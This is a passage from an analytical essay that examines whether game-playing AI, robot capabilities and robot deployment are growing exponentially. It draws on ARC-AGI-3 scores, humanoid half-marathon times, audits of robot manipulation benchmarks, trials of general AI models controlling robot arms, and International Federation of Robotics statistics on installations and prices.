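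The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent is good evidence of a large gain in ability, but it can't show whether progress accelerated. The score doubled about every three and a half weeks on average, but it cannot double again because the maximum is 100. ARC Prize also designs its tests around things that people can do and current models cannot, so each new test starts near zero. It observed that models tend either to work out a game's rules and then play about as efficiently as people, or not to work them out at all. A steady improvement in this ability could therefore produce a sudden rise in scores, much as a steady rise in Elo can quickly turn a player from usually losing to usually winning against the same opponent.

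### From closed games to open problems

Games suit computers better than most work does, because the rules are complete, the score shows who won, and a program can play millions of times for only the cost of electricity and hardware. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service until 2020.

Practice accounts for a large part of the difference between progress in games and in driving. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, or about 1,500 years of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. That took Waymo many years and billions of dollars. OpenAI Five got thirty times as much practice at Dota 2 in ten months. Waymo also uses simulation, but its simulated streets are only as accurate as their makers' knowledge of real ones, while OpenAI Five practiced in the actual game.

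Success in games does carry over to some other problems, especially those with a clear score. Weather forecasts, for example, can be checked against the actual weather a few days later. Thompson and colleagues found that the average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the forecasters' computing power grew by 48 per cent a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about a third of a degree, the same pattern as in chess. The same study found a similar relationship for protein folding, where predicted shapes can be compared with measured ones, but from only five data points.

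General AI could progress differently from game programs. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* notes that a chess program gains only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware, whereas a very rough calculation suggests that human brains gain about 300 points from each doubling in size. If general models scale more like brains, the slow progress of chess programs is a poor guide to them. But AI Impacts also points out that if general ability is made up of many narrow skills that pass through the human range at different times, it would probably not rise much faster than those skills do.

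The drop in how much practice programs need may matter more than any of their scores. The Atari program of 2015 needed weeks of play to learn one game, while Astra worked out most of ARC-AGI-3's puzzles in fewer moves than a typical person. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Astra had already trained on vast amounts of other data, but a system that can learn a new task in a few dozen attempts doesn't need a perfect simulator. That would remove one of the main obstacles outside games. Others would remain because, unlike many real tasks, ARC Prize's puzzles always respond to the same action in the same way, have a definite end, and do no damage when a player makes a wrong move.

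## Are robots becoming capable at an exponential rate?

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, a member of IBM's team moved the pieces for it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move about. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

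Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is a recent human skill that takes conscious effort. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. A more practical one is that text and game positions exist in digital form by the billion, but someone has to record a robot's movements. The paradox concerns the order in which machines acquire skills, and it doesn't imply that robots improve slowly once they have started.

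### Why walking and manipulation have different records

A walking robot deals mainly with its own body and the ground. Engineers can measure the body once, simulate it, and train thousands of copies in parallel by trial and error on varied floors. Handling objects, or manipulation, depends on properties nobody has measured, such as how heavy a particular bag is, how slippery it is and how far it sags when a finger presses it. Mistakes in manipulation are also harder to recover from, because a dropped glass may break, whereas a robot that stumbles can often take another step.

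Walking is also easier to measure than manipulation, because a race has a set distance and a recorded time. No common test of manipulation has been widely adopted after four decades of attempts, according to *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026). Contests set every robot the same task, but they are expensive to attend and hard to repeat. Standard sets of objects let any laboratory take part, but nobody verifies the reported results. Simulations are cheap and repeatable but only approximate the physics of contact.

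### Walking and running, 2015 to 2026

In June 2015 DARPA, the agency behind the driverless car races, held the final of its Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could help after a disaster like the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, climb out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb some stairs. Human operators directed the robots over a deliberately unreliable radio link. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, a South Korean robot called DRC-Hubo, took just under 45 minutes and avoided much of the walking by kneeling and rolling on wheels. Many of the others fell, some while trying to open the door.

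In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about 2 hours 40 minutes, according to the Beijing government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). The fastest human that day took 1 hour 2 minutes. Asia Times reported that the next two robots took 3 hours 37 minutes and 4 hours 50 minutes, and that only six finished. Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) describes one robot that fell at the starting line and another whose head came off and rolled along the ground. Teams could change batteries, or substitute another robot for a ten-minute penalty. TechNode (2025) reported that the winner changed batteries three times. Most teams swapped robots during the race, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll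 Be Back* (2025).

A year later, the best robots outran people. A remotely controlled robot from the phone maker Honor finished first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the rules multiplied remote-control times by 1.2, for an adjusted time of about 58 minutes. The title went to another Honor robot, which steered itself and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds (CGTN, 2026). That beat the men's world record of about 57 minutes, which Jacob Kiplimo had set the month before (Jones, *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, 2026). A few robots still stumbled or veered off course (WDEF, *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon world record in Beijing*, 2026).

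The winning speed rose from 7.9 to 25.1 kilometres an hour in twelve months, equivalent to doubling every seven months. At that rate, the winner in April 2027 would average 80 kilometres an hour and finish in 16 minutes. This is not a realistic forecast, because legs, motors and batteries have physical limits. Two races are also too few to show whether the growth is exponential, and much of the gain came from starting at a slow jogging pace.

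The reasons for the gain were also specific to running. An Honor engineer, quoted by PBS (2026), credited legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system. These help a robot run for an hour without overheating but do little for one in a cluttered kitchen. A better sign of general progress is that laboratories no longer have to solve walking themselves. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) note in *Claude plays robotics* that pretrained walking controllers are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots, so the user only has to send a speed and a direction.

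### Picking goods and turning a cube

Amazon ran annual contests from 2015 to 2017 in which robots handled mixed warehouse goods. In 2015 the winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of twelve items in twenty minutes, or 30 an hour. In 2016 a team from Delft won with about 100 an hour and failed on about one attempt in six. A person picked about 400 an hour. The winning rate more than tripled in a year, but there is no comparable third result, because in 2017 Amazon changed the rules to include items that teams saw only shortly before their run, and then ended the series.

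In 2019, OpenAI demonstrated a five-fingered robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the fingers. The network trained only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, with friction, sizes and weights varied randomly so that it would also work on the real hand. The hand solved scrambles that needed 15 face turns 60 per cent of the time, but the hardest scrambles, which need 26, only 20 per cent of the time.

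If every turn had the same chance of success, those results would imply that the hand succeeded at 94 to 97 per cent of its turns. That rate is impressive for a single turn but too low for 26 in a row. Manipulation jobs usually take many steps, so a robot must be extremely reliable at each step to finish a job often. To complete a ten-step job nine times out of ten, it has to succeed at each step about 99 per cent of the time. OpenAI closed its robotics team within two years, and one of its leaders said this was because other fields had more data to learn from.

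### Robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a neural network trained on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, in the hope that it can then do new ones. Most are vision-language-action models, which are first trained on images and text and then learn to produce movements from a camera image and an instruction. Google DeepMind's RT-2 established this approach in 2023. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and π0, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, followed in 2024. In 2025 the humanoid maker Figure presented Helix, in which a slow model interprets the scene and a fast one updates the movements 200 times a second.

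Some developers now claim that robots follow scaling laws like those of language models. A scaling law usually says that error falls by the same factor every time the training data grow by the same factor:

error = C · D^(−α)

Here D is the amount of data, C is a constant and α determines how quickly error falls as data increase. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. If α is 0.2, that is 32 times as much, so a firm whose data doubled every year would halve its error only every five years. Exponential growth in data would then reduce error exponentially, but at a much slower rate.

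In 2024 a team at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks, such as pouring water, and tested the resulting programs on real robots. Success in unfamiliar places rose roughly as a power law with the number of different places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. In 2025 the start-up Generalist reported a power law for its own model after training on 270,000 hours of real manipulation. That law describes how closely the model predicted the next movement in a recording, not how often a robot finished a job.

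These models do badly at tasks with several steps. *LADDER* (2026), a set of 145 simulated tasks, varies the number of steps while keeping the surroundings and the size of the objects the same. Robot models succeeded at 85.4 per cent of one-step tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, 26.9 per cent of two-step tasks and none of the five-step tasks. Compounding errors explain only part of this drop, because models that kept their one-step success rate at each step would have completed 73 per cent of two-step tasks and 45 per cent of five-step tasks. The models had learned mostly from short demonstrations, and they needed another program to break a long instruction into pieces. With such a program, success on tasks of two to ten steps rose only to between 20 and 23 per cent.

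### An audit of the standard tests

Scores on the most popular tests suggest that robots have become much better at manipulation. The best scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, are close to 100 per cent, and 79 papers reported results on it in March 2026 alone. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, checked whether a high score on LIBERO and four other tests is evidence of general skill.

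Researchers built a deliberately weak program with about 90 million parameters and no previous robot training. It couldn't read instructions, so it identified each task by its number in a list. On three of the four parts of the LIBERO benchmark, it came within one percentage point of the best published result. It beat OpenVLA, which is nearly eighty times larger, on all four. A program can therefore score about as well as leading general robot models on LIBERO without being able to read instructions. It did less well on other benchmarks. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it scored 18.8 per cent, while the best published model scored 79.2.

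Jiang and colleagues also looked at claims of new records. From the published averages, they could prove that the gain was statistically significant in only 19.8 per cent of cases on LIBERO, compared with 73.7 per cent on a newer test called RoboTwin 2.0. The other gains may still be real, because published averages often contain too little information to tell.

On another test, CALVIN, the toy blocks start each trial in the same positions. When the auditors moved them to other positions from the range used in training, one leading model's average fell from 4.17 tasks completed out of five to 3.14. On a fourth test, SimplerEnv, small programs of 22 million parameters, each trained for one task on examples very close to the test cases, did almost as well as a model with 900 million parameters. But scores hardly changed when the auditors drew new test cases by the original rules, so the models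 had not memorised particular cases.

Results on a harder test, RoboDojo, suggest that popular benchmarks such as LIBERO overstate how capable these models are. RoboDojo has 42 tasks, including stacking, pouring, sorting and inserting tubes in a rack. A version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model scored 100 per cent on one part of LIBERO, but the standard π0.5 completed only 6.9 per cent of RoboDojo's simulated trials. Rising LIBERO scores therefore don't measure how fast robots are improving.

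### General AI models as robot controllers

In 2026 researchers began to connect general AI models, with no special training in robotics, directly to robots. Berman and colleagues, who published their tests with the AI company Anthropic in July, gave models several kinds of control over simulated arms, four-legged robots and a humanoid. Models that moved an arm directly completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the LIBERO tasks. None ever got the 29-joint humanoid to stand up from the floor.

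The models struggle to control legged robots in large part because they are too slow. Balancing in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models computed. A robot arm on a fixed base can stay still between commands, which makes it a more realistic use for such models.

The models did much better when they supervised a pretrained robot model, but on the standard tasks they all did worse than the robot model did alone. Small changes to the tools mattered as much as the choice of model. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, got a tool that let it move a red cross over the camera image and read the distance to whatever was under it, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent.

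Across the whole set of tests, Claude Opus 4 scored lowest, at 0.115, and Mythos Preview scored highest, at 0.389. The models appeared a little under a year apart, so the score doubled about every six months. That is fast, but the estimate rests on two models and a score that averages very different tasks. The real robots also made elementary mistakes. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sent a four-legged robot charging at a glass door because the glass reflected the table the robot was looking for.

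By September the results with robot arms were much better. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra three camera views of the simulated RoboDojo tasks and let it choose where the robot's two grippers should go. It succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 trials, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public ranking. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9 per cent with the same controls.

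| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra led because it did better on tasks that require understanding what someone wants. It could arrange tiles to make the largest number, a task that nearly every specialised model failed, but it knocked over towers while reaching for the next block. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages but did not give these to the specialised models. Showing Astra an example of a completed task lowered its success rate from 22.9 per cent to 17.9 per cent when the example included images, and to 12.9 per cent when it was only text.

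Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real arms but stopped because it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements that damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. But in the same month, *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in seven of eight real setups. It assembled parts after watching a video, built block towers from a picture, turned six dice to show a chosen number, threw objects at a target and folded towels with two arms.

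The two teams gave the model different tools. In the successful trials, Astra had a camera that measures depth, could write its own programs to calculate positions, and had up to two hours for each attempt. In the trials that caused damage, it had to judge depth from ordinary images and could only send target positions. Most of the successful setups were tested only ten times, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

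Success was also slow and expensive, with average times ranging from 11 minutes for a throw to 51 for a towel and average model costs from $7 to $24. A faster version that grouped several movements into one request succeeded in 24 of 25 trials and cut the average assembly time from 37 minutes to under 8. An engineering change like this can make a robot several times faster within weeks, but the same change can't keep producing such gains indefinitely.

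Other evaluations also show that general models plan better than they handle objects. On *LADDER*'s long tasks, a system that used Astra to choose the robot's movements succeeded about 62 per cent of the time, far more often than specialised models, but it was slow and expensive. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found Astra strong at navigation but unreliable at moving an object within a hand.

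In November, *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reported an AI agent that passed 48.1 per cent of RoboDojo configurations within three attempts. This is about double Astra's 22.5 per cent in September, but the extra attempts probably explain the difference. Three independent tries at Astra's rate would succeed at least once 53 per cent of the time if all tasks were equally hard. The agent did show some ingenuity when it had to sort five nesting dolls by size, using the gap between the robot's fingers as a ruler.

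### The claim of a 53.9-day doubling time

The strongest claim of exponential progress in robots comes from *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, October 2026), which tested nine general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a real two-armed robot. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Most of the team work at Robocurve, which had also published robot tests of Astra when OpenAI released it.

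The six tasks were stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. The team tested some models at several levels of reasoning effort or speed, for a total of 15 configurations, and gave each configuration 20 trials per task. A model received three camera views, set a position and angle for each gripper, then received the result and set them again, up to 40 times. Software limited how far an arm could move in one action.

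Each task gave partial credit. For example, a model scored 25 per cent for putting one of three objects in the safe, and 100 per cent for putting in all three and closing the lid. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average, 48.4 per cent, 0.13 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Leet and colleagues fitted a log-linear trend to the scores of models that had set a new record on their release, and found a doubling time of 53.9 days between July and October.

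The models did improve within those months. In bowl stacking, the five stronger models succeeded in at least 70 per cent of trials and the four weaker ones in at most 25 per cent. The weaker GPT models closed the gripper on nothing about 60 per cent of the time, while the stronger models mostly did so between 32 and 39 per cent of the time. A bowl's thin rim gives the same gripper reading as an empty grip, so the only reliable check is to try lifting the bowl. The stronger models consistently did this, while the weaker ones often let go and tried again.

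The doubling time is much less certain. The earliest model in the record came out on 9 July, so the fitted line covers only about twelve weeks, or one and a half doublings, and few models set records in that time. Leet and colleagues resampled their trials 20,000 times and got a 95 per cent interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. The estimates cluster around 53 days when Argon's tiny lead counts as a record and around 42 when it doesn't. The interval accounts for luck in the trials, but not for the choice of six tasks or the short period.

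Some of the measured trend may also come from running newer models at higher effort. Leet and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 only at medium effort, but ran its successor, Opus 5.5, at medium, high and extra-high effort and counted its best result. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2 per cent at high effort and about 48.3 per cent at extra-high, so about ten points of its score came from a setting they did not try on Opus 5.

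Another weakness is that GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test, watched the videos and decided which steps each model had completed. Any favouritism towards OpenAI can't have been overwhelming, since models from Google and Anthropic came first and second. But the grader could also have made ordinary mistakes, such as failing to notice that a pen cap isn't quite on. Having people grade a sample of the same videos would show how often this happens.

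The score largely measures how much a model gets done within the limit of 40 actions. Leet and colleagues found that models usually made steady progress until they finished, ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, and they think a higher limit would almost certainly have raised every model's completion rate. The doubling time might also be quite different with a limit of 100, because slower models would gain more from the extra actions.

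The trend also cannot continue for long on this scale, because a score of 48.4 per cent can double only once more before reaching the maximum, which would take about eight weeks at the fitted rate. Partial credit makes the robots look closer to finishing tasks than they are, since full completion was rare on most tasks. On the bottle task, the nine models' best configurations stood up one bottle in only 6 of 180 trials and never stood up two. An open-ended measure, such as the time horizon that METR uses for software tasks, would be a much better test of exponential growth.

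Leet and colleagues report two quantities with no fixed maximum. The best rate of work rose from 12.4 to 54.4 completed steps an hour in 57 days, and the lowest cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days. These trends rest on only four and three record-setting models, respectively, and the researchers call them exploratory. The two gains also came from different models. The fastest model costs $4.51 per step, and the cheapest takes more than four minutes per step. Argon, which had the best score, completed only 7.1 steps an hour, fewer than the fastest model completed in July.

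### The dispute over data for dexterity

Brooks thinks that developers are collecting the wrong data. In Fernholz's *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, he argues that people have ways to record and pass on words and images, but nothing comparable for touch. A video of someone tying a shoelace shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when the lace starts to slip. In an essay of September 2025, he pointed to an experiment in which a woman with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match, although she could see it. In his scorecard, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

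Other roboticists answer that they can add touch sensors, or record the forces a robot measures while a person operates it remotely. Fernholz reports that nobody knows whether this will be cheap enough. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, objects instead that a general-purpose robot doesn't need human-level dexterity to be valuable. That seems right for warehouses, but it doesn't contradict Brooks's prediction about hands.

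The 2026 results count both for and against Brooks. In trials by Jia and colleagues, Astra assembled parts and turned dice using cameras, a two-fingered gripper and readings from the arm's own motors. So a robot can do some fiddly work without anything like human touch, given half an hour. But Astra scored 4 per cent on precision tasks, as one would expect if knowledge from text and pictures helps much less with contact than with planning. Zhang and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether Astra lacks physical knowledge or just needs better vision and controls.

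Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned about the quantity of data. In 2025 he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model, and he called the shortfall in robotics a 100,000-year data gap. The estimate is roughly right, since reading 11 trillion words at 240 words a minute would take about 87,000 years without a break. He doubts that the usual substitutes will close the gap soon. Simulation works well for walking but poorly for manipulation, video does not give a hand's exact movements in three dimensions, and a person who operates a robot for eight hours produces only eight hours of data.

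Generalist's 270,000 hours come to about 31 years, so Goldberg's total is more than 3,000 times larger. The company said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that constant rate it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total, but only about twelve if its data doubled every year. Whether the gap matters for the coming decade therefore depends on whether the supply of data grows exponentially, and that supply depends partly on how many robots are at work.

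People who expect scaling to succeed can also question the comparison. An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects may teach different amounts, and a child learns to use its hands in a few years, not thousands. Astra did well on open-ended tasks without any robot training, so robots may be able to learn much of what they need from text and images. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that are useful enough to sell now, and having them collect data as they work, as Waymo's cars do.

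## Are robots spreading exponentially?

How much data working robots can supply depends on how many there are. The best counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, which surveys nearly all makers of industrial robots. These are reprogrammable machines, mostly arms, that move along three or more axes. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 per cent on 2024, and that 5 million were in operation.

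### Industrial robots since the 1990s

IFR calculates the 5 million figure. It assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years and then goes out of service, except in Japan, where the national association makes its own estimate (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, 2021). The stock is therefore roughly the sum of the last 12 years' installations. With a 15-year working life, the 2012 stock would have been 1.5 million instead of 1,235,000, according to the *Executive Summary* (2013) of IFR's report on 2012.

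The 2005 figures below come from the *World robotics 2006 executive summary* (2007). For 2019, the number of installations comes from Process Online's *World robot utilisation up 12%*, and the stock comes from The Robot Report.

| Year | Installed that year | Growth per year since previous row | In operation | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 126,700 | | 923,000 | |
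| 2012 | 159,346 | 3% | 1,235,000 | 4% |
| 2019 | 373,000 | 13% | 2.7 million | 12% |
| 2025 | about 602,000 | 8% | 5 million | 11% |

The 1990s are harder to compare because the definitions in Japan's series changed between 2000 and 2001 to match other countries' (IFR (2025)), but the twelve-year rule gives a rough average. Under that rule, the 923,000 robots in use in 2005 were those installed since 1994. Subtracting the robots installed in 2004 and 2005 leaves about 700,000, or 70,000 a year from 1994 to 2003. Factories installed about 97,000 in 2004, which suggests growth of around 6 per cent a year from the late 1990s.

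Annual robot installations grew by an average of 8 per cent a year between 2005 and 2025, doubling about every nine years. They would have reached about 276,000 in 2015 at a constant growth rate, or 364,000 with equal yearly increases. The actual number was below 259,000, since installations more than doubled in the six years to 2021, when they reached 517,385 (IFR, *World Robotics Report*, 2022). The twenty-year record therefore looks exponential rather than linear, with slightly faster growth in the second decade (at least 9 per cent a year) than in the first (at most 7 per cent).

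But most of the second decade's growth came before 2022. Inzonex's *Industrial robot installations worldwide*, which uses IFR's revised data, lists 526,000 installations in 2021, 553,000 in 2022, 541,000 in 2023 and 542,000 in 2024. Even with the rise in 2025, growth since 2021 has averaged only 3 per cent a year.

The stock of robots in use has kept growing faster than annual installations because it includes twelve years of purchases. Factories installed about 602,000 robots in 2025, while the 179,000 sold in 2013 (Baroncelli, *Global robotics industry*, 2014) dropped out of the count. The net gain of 423,000 was 9 per cent of the previous year's stock, which Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025) puts at 4,664,000. If factories kept installing 600,000 a year, the stock would grow until about 2036 and then level off at 7.2 million.

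IFR expects robot installations to grow by 7 to 8 per cent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. Its earlier forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 2006 it predicted a stock of 1,112,500 robots at the end of 2009, but installations collapsed that year and the stock was 1,021,000. In 2013 it expected installations to grow by 6 per cent a year from 2014 to 2016, but they grew by 13 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019.

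### How much of the growth is China

| Year | China | Rest of the world | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4,500 | 122,200 | 4% |
| 2012 | about 23,000 | 136,000 | 14% |
| 2024 | 295,000 | 247,000 | 54% |
| 2025 | 354,000 | about 248,000 | 59% |

Annual robot installations in China grew nearly 80-fold in twenty years, doubling about every three years. In the rest of the world they only doubled over the same period, and China accounted for nearly all of the global increase in 2025. In Japan they fell from 50,500 in 2005 to 36,219 in 2025.

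The table somewhat overstates China's growth because its 2012 figure leaves out robots from Chinese makers, who sold 195,000 in China in 2025. Foreign makers' sales there grew from about 23,000 in 2012 to 159,000 in 2025, or 16 per cent a year, still about three times the pace elsewhere.

Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, should show how much room is left for more robots, but China's figure has been unreliable. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea leads world in industrial robot adoption* (2024) reported it as 470 for 2023, third in the world. A year later IFR used updated figures for the Chinese workforce and got 166, which put China 22nd, according to IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026). The figure fell because IFR was dividing by many more workers, not because China had fewer robots.

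The latest world average for robot density is also doubtful. It rose 15 per cent in 2025, from 132 to 152, although density rose by only 10 per cent in Asia, 5 per cent in North America and 4 per cent in the European Union. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year when the country installed 30,000 robots. Both suggest that IFR again changed the employment figures it uses to calculate density.

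Long-run figures for single countries are more reliable. From 2005 to 2025, Germany went from 171 to 469 robots per 10,000 workers, growing 5 per cent a year, and the United States went from 90 to 323, growing 7 per cent a year. Japan rose only from 352 to 452, though its older count included more kinds of machine. South Korea has bought around 31,000 robots a year since 2019, and if that continues, its stock will level off at about 370,000. Robot numbers in these countries look like S-curves at different stages.

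China had 193 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025. IFR's *Roboterdichte* (2026) reports that this was 147 per cent more than in 2020, or growth of about 20 per cent a year. At that pace China would reach Germany's present density around 2030. It could go on to South Korea's level, but the fastest part of the world's growth comes from one country catching up with others, which can't continue indefinitely.

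### Why robots get cheaper slowly

Between 1990 and 2005 the price of an industrial robot fell by 46 per cent in constant dollars. After adjusting for better performance, IFR estimated that the price fell by 78 per cent, or by half about every seven years. Robot performance per dollar was therefore about 4.5 times as high in 2005 as in 1990. If computing power per dollar doubled every eighteen months, it became about a thousand times as high over the same period.

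Even the 78 per cent figure probably overstates the fall in price. Five manufacturers gave IFR list prices for two models each year, along with their payload, accuracy, speed and reach. IFR then estimated what a robot as good as the 2005 model would have cost in earlier years, assuming that cost rises in proportion to these features. As Jurkat and colleagues point out, an ordinary price index instead tracks the price of a product of constant quality. A factory that doesn't need the extra speed or reach also gains nothing from that part of the fall.

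Prices have since kept falling at much the same slow rate. The 2012 market was worth about $8.7 billion, or roughly $55,000 per robot. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that refers to 2024, the average was about $31,000, a fall of a little under 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. Part of the fall comes from a shift towards smaller, cheaper robots.

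Robot prices have fallen slowly mainly because computing makes up little of a robot's cost. In its price index, IFR gave a weight of 20 per cent to the control unit, which is usually a computer, and 80 per cent to mechanical parts (arms, drives, sensors, casings and steel structures). Chip makers can fit the same calculation on a smaller piece of silicon every few years, but motors and gearboxes get weaker when they shrink. A motor still has to produce enough force to lift a car door, and its gearbox has to carry that force without bending or wearing out.

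The robot accounts for only about a third of what a factory pays for a working system. The rest goes on software, grippers, conveyors, the engineers who assemble the system, and fences or sensors that keep people away from the arm. At these proportions, a free control unit would cut the system's price by about 7 per cent. IFR adds that customers outside the car industry often need bespoke systems, which helped to stop nominal prices falling after 2000.

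Better AI could speed up the spread of robots by reducing the other two-thirds of a system's cost. A robot that a worker could instruct in plain language would need less of an engineer's time, and IFR says that easier programming is already lowering deployment costs. IFR's old price index would not have captured these savings because it did not measure the cost of whole systems.

### Warehouse and service robots

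IFR separately counts service robots, which work outside manufacturing at tasks such as moving goods, cleaning floors or guiding visitors. Firms bought 16,067 professional service robots in 2012, 158,000 in 2022 (IFR, *Staff Shortage Boosts Service Robots*, 2023) and almost 250,000 in 2025 (IFR, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Sales doubled about every three years from 2012 to 2022, but from 2022 to 2025 they grew at a pace that would double them about every four and a half years.

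Those rates are much less certain than the ones for industrial robots. IFR reports sales by a sample of suppliers (238 in the 2026 edition), doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, and warns that the sample changes every year. The mix of products has changed too. Military robots, mostly drones, made up nearly 40 per cent of the 2012 total, while transport and logistics robots made up 47 per cent in 2025.

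By the end of 2005, the world had installed 1,130 transport and logistics robots, a category that includes warehouse robots. Firms bought 117,500 in 2025 alone. IFR says sales rose 21 per cent from 2024, but RoboticsTomorrow's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* gives IFR's earlier total for 2024 as 102,900, which makes the rise 14 per cent. A change in the sample would explain the difference.

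Still, this is the strongest case for rapid growth among robots that firms already use routinely. A warehouse can have smooth floors and standard shelves, so its robots need little of the dexterity that general-purpose machines lack. Firms can also rent the robots, which is now the main way they pay for them in the United States. Other service robots have done less well, and sales of hospitality robots fell by 11 per cent in 2024.

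### Humanoids in factories and homes

Humanoid robots are too new to show a sales trend. Kraus, Graf and Bregler (2025) wrote in the foreword to IFR's 2025 edition that humanoid sales had so far been "very limited". IFR counted about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) in 2025, compared with some 600,000 sales of industrial robots. It publishes each year's count the following autumn, so its 2026 figure is due in late 2027.

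Manufacturers intend these 7,000 humanoids for commercial work, not research or entertainment. But IFR says that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. It also says the business case is weak, particularly in industry. Sales at this stage show that firms want to try humanoids, but repeat orders would be better evidence that the robots pay for themselves.

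Some enthusiasts claim that humanoids could be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots in 130 million households. Even if all 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 went to American homes and none ever broke, the total would have to grow more than 1,800-fold in five years. That means multiplying by 4.5 every year, or doubling every five and a half months. At that rate, households would have to receive about 10 million robots in 2030 alone, nearly 17 times the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. Even with ten times as many robots at the start, the total would have to nearly triple every year.

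SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is a useful benchmark for how fast complicated hardware can spread. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks, who did not foresee this growth, calculates it at 38 per cent a year and calls that very high for any complex technology. If the number of humanoids grew at the same rate, there would be about 35,000 in 2030, enough for one American household in 3,700. The total would not reach 13 million until about 2049.

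Falcon 9 had two advantages that household robots lack. SpaceX reuses its boosters, so it can add launches without building a new rocket each time, and it was its own customer for about half of the launches. A humanoid maker could also use its robots in its own factories, but it can't supply 13 million homes that way.

Waymo's weekly rides have grown faster than Falcon 9, and for a time they doubled about as fast as the household claim requires. But one car can give many rides a week, whereas each household would need its own robot. Households bought about 34 million consumer robots worldwide in 2025, but most were built for a single chore, such as vacuuming.

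A household humanoid would also have to be safe around children and pets. Brooks predicts that, without new kinds of mechanical systems, walking humanoids will be too dangerous to be near people until at least 2036. If he is right, sales of humanoids for fenced-off parts of factories and warehouses could still grow quickly while the number in homes stayed close to zero.

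## Have general AI models speeded up since 2024?

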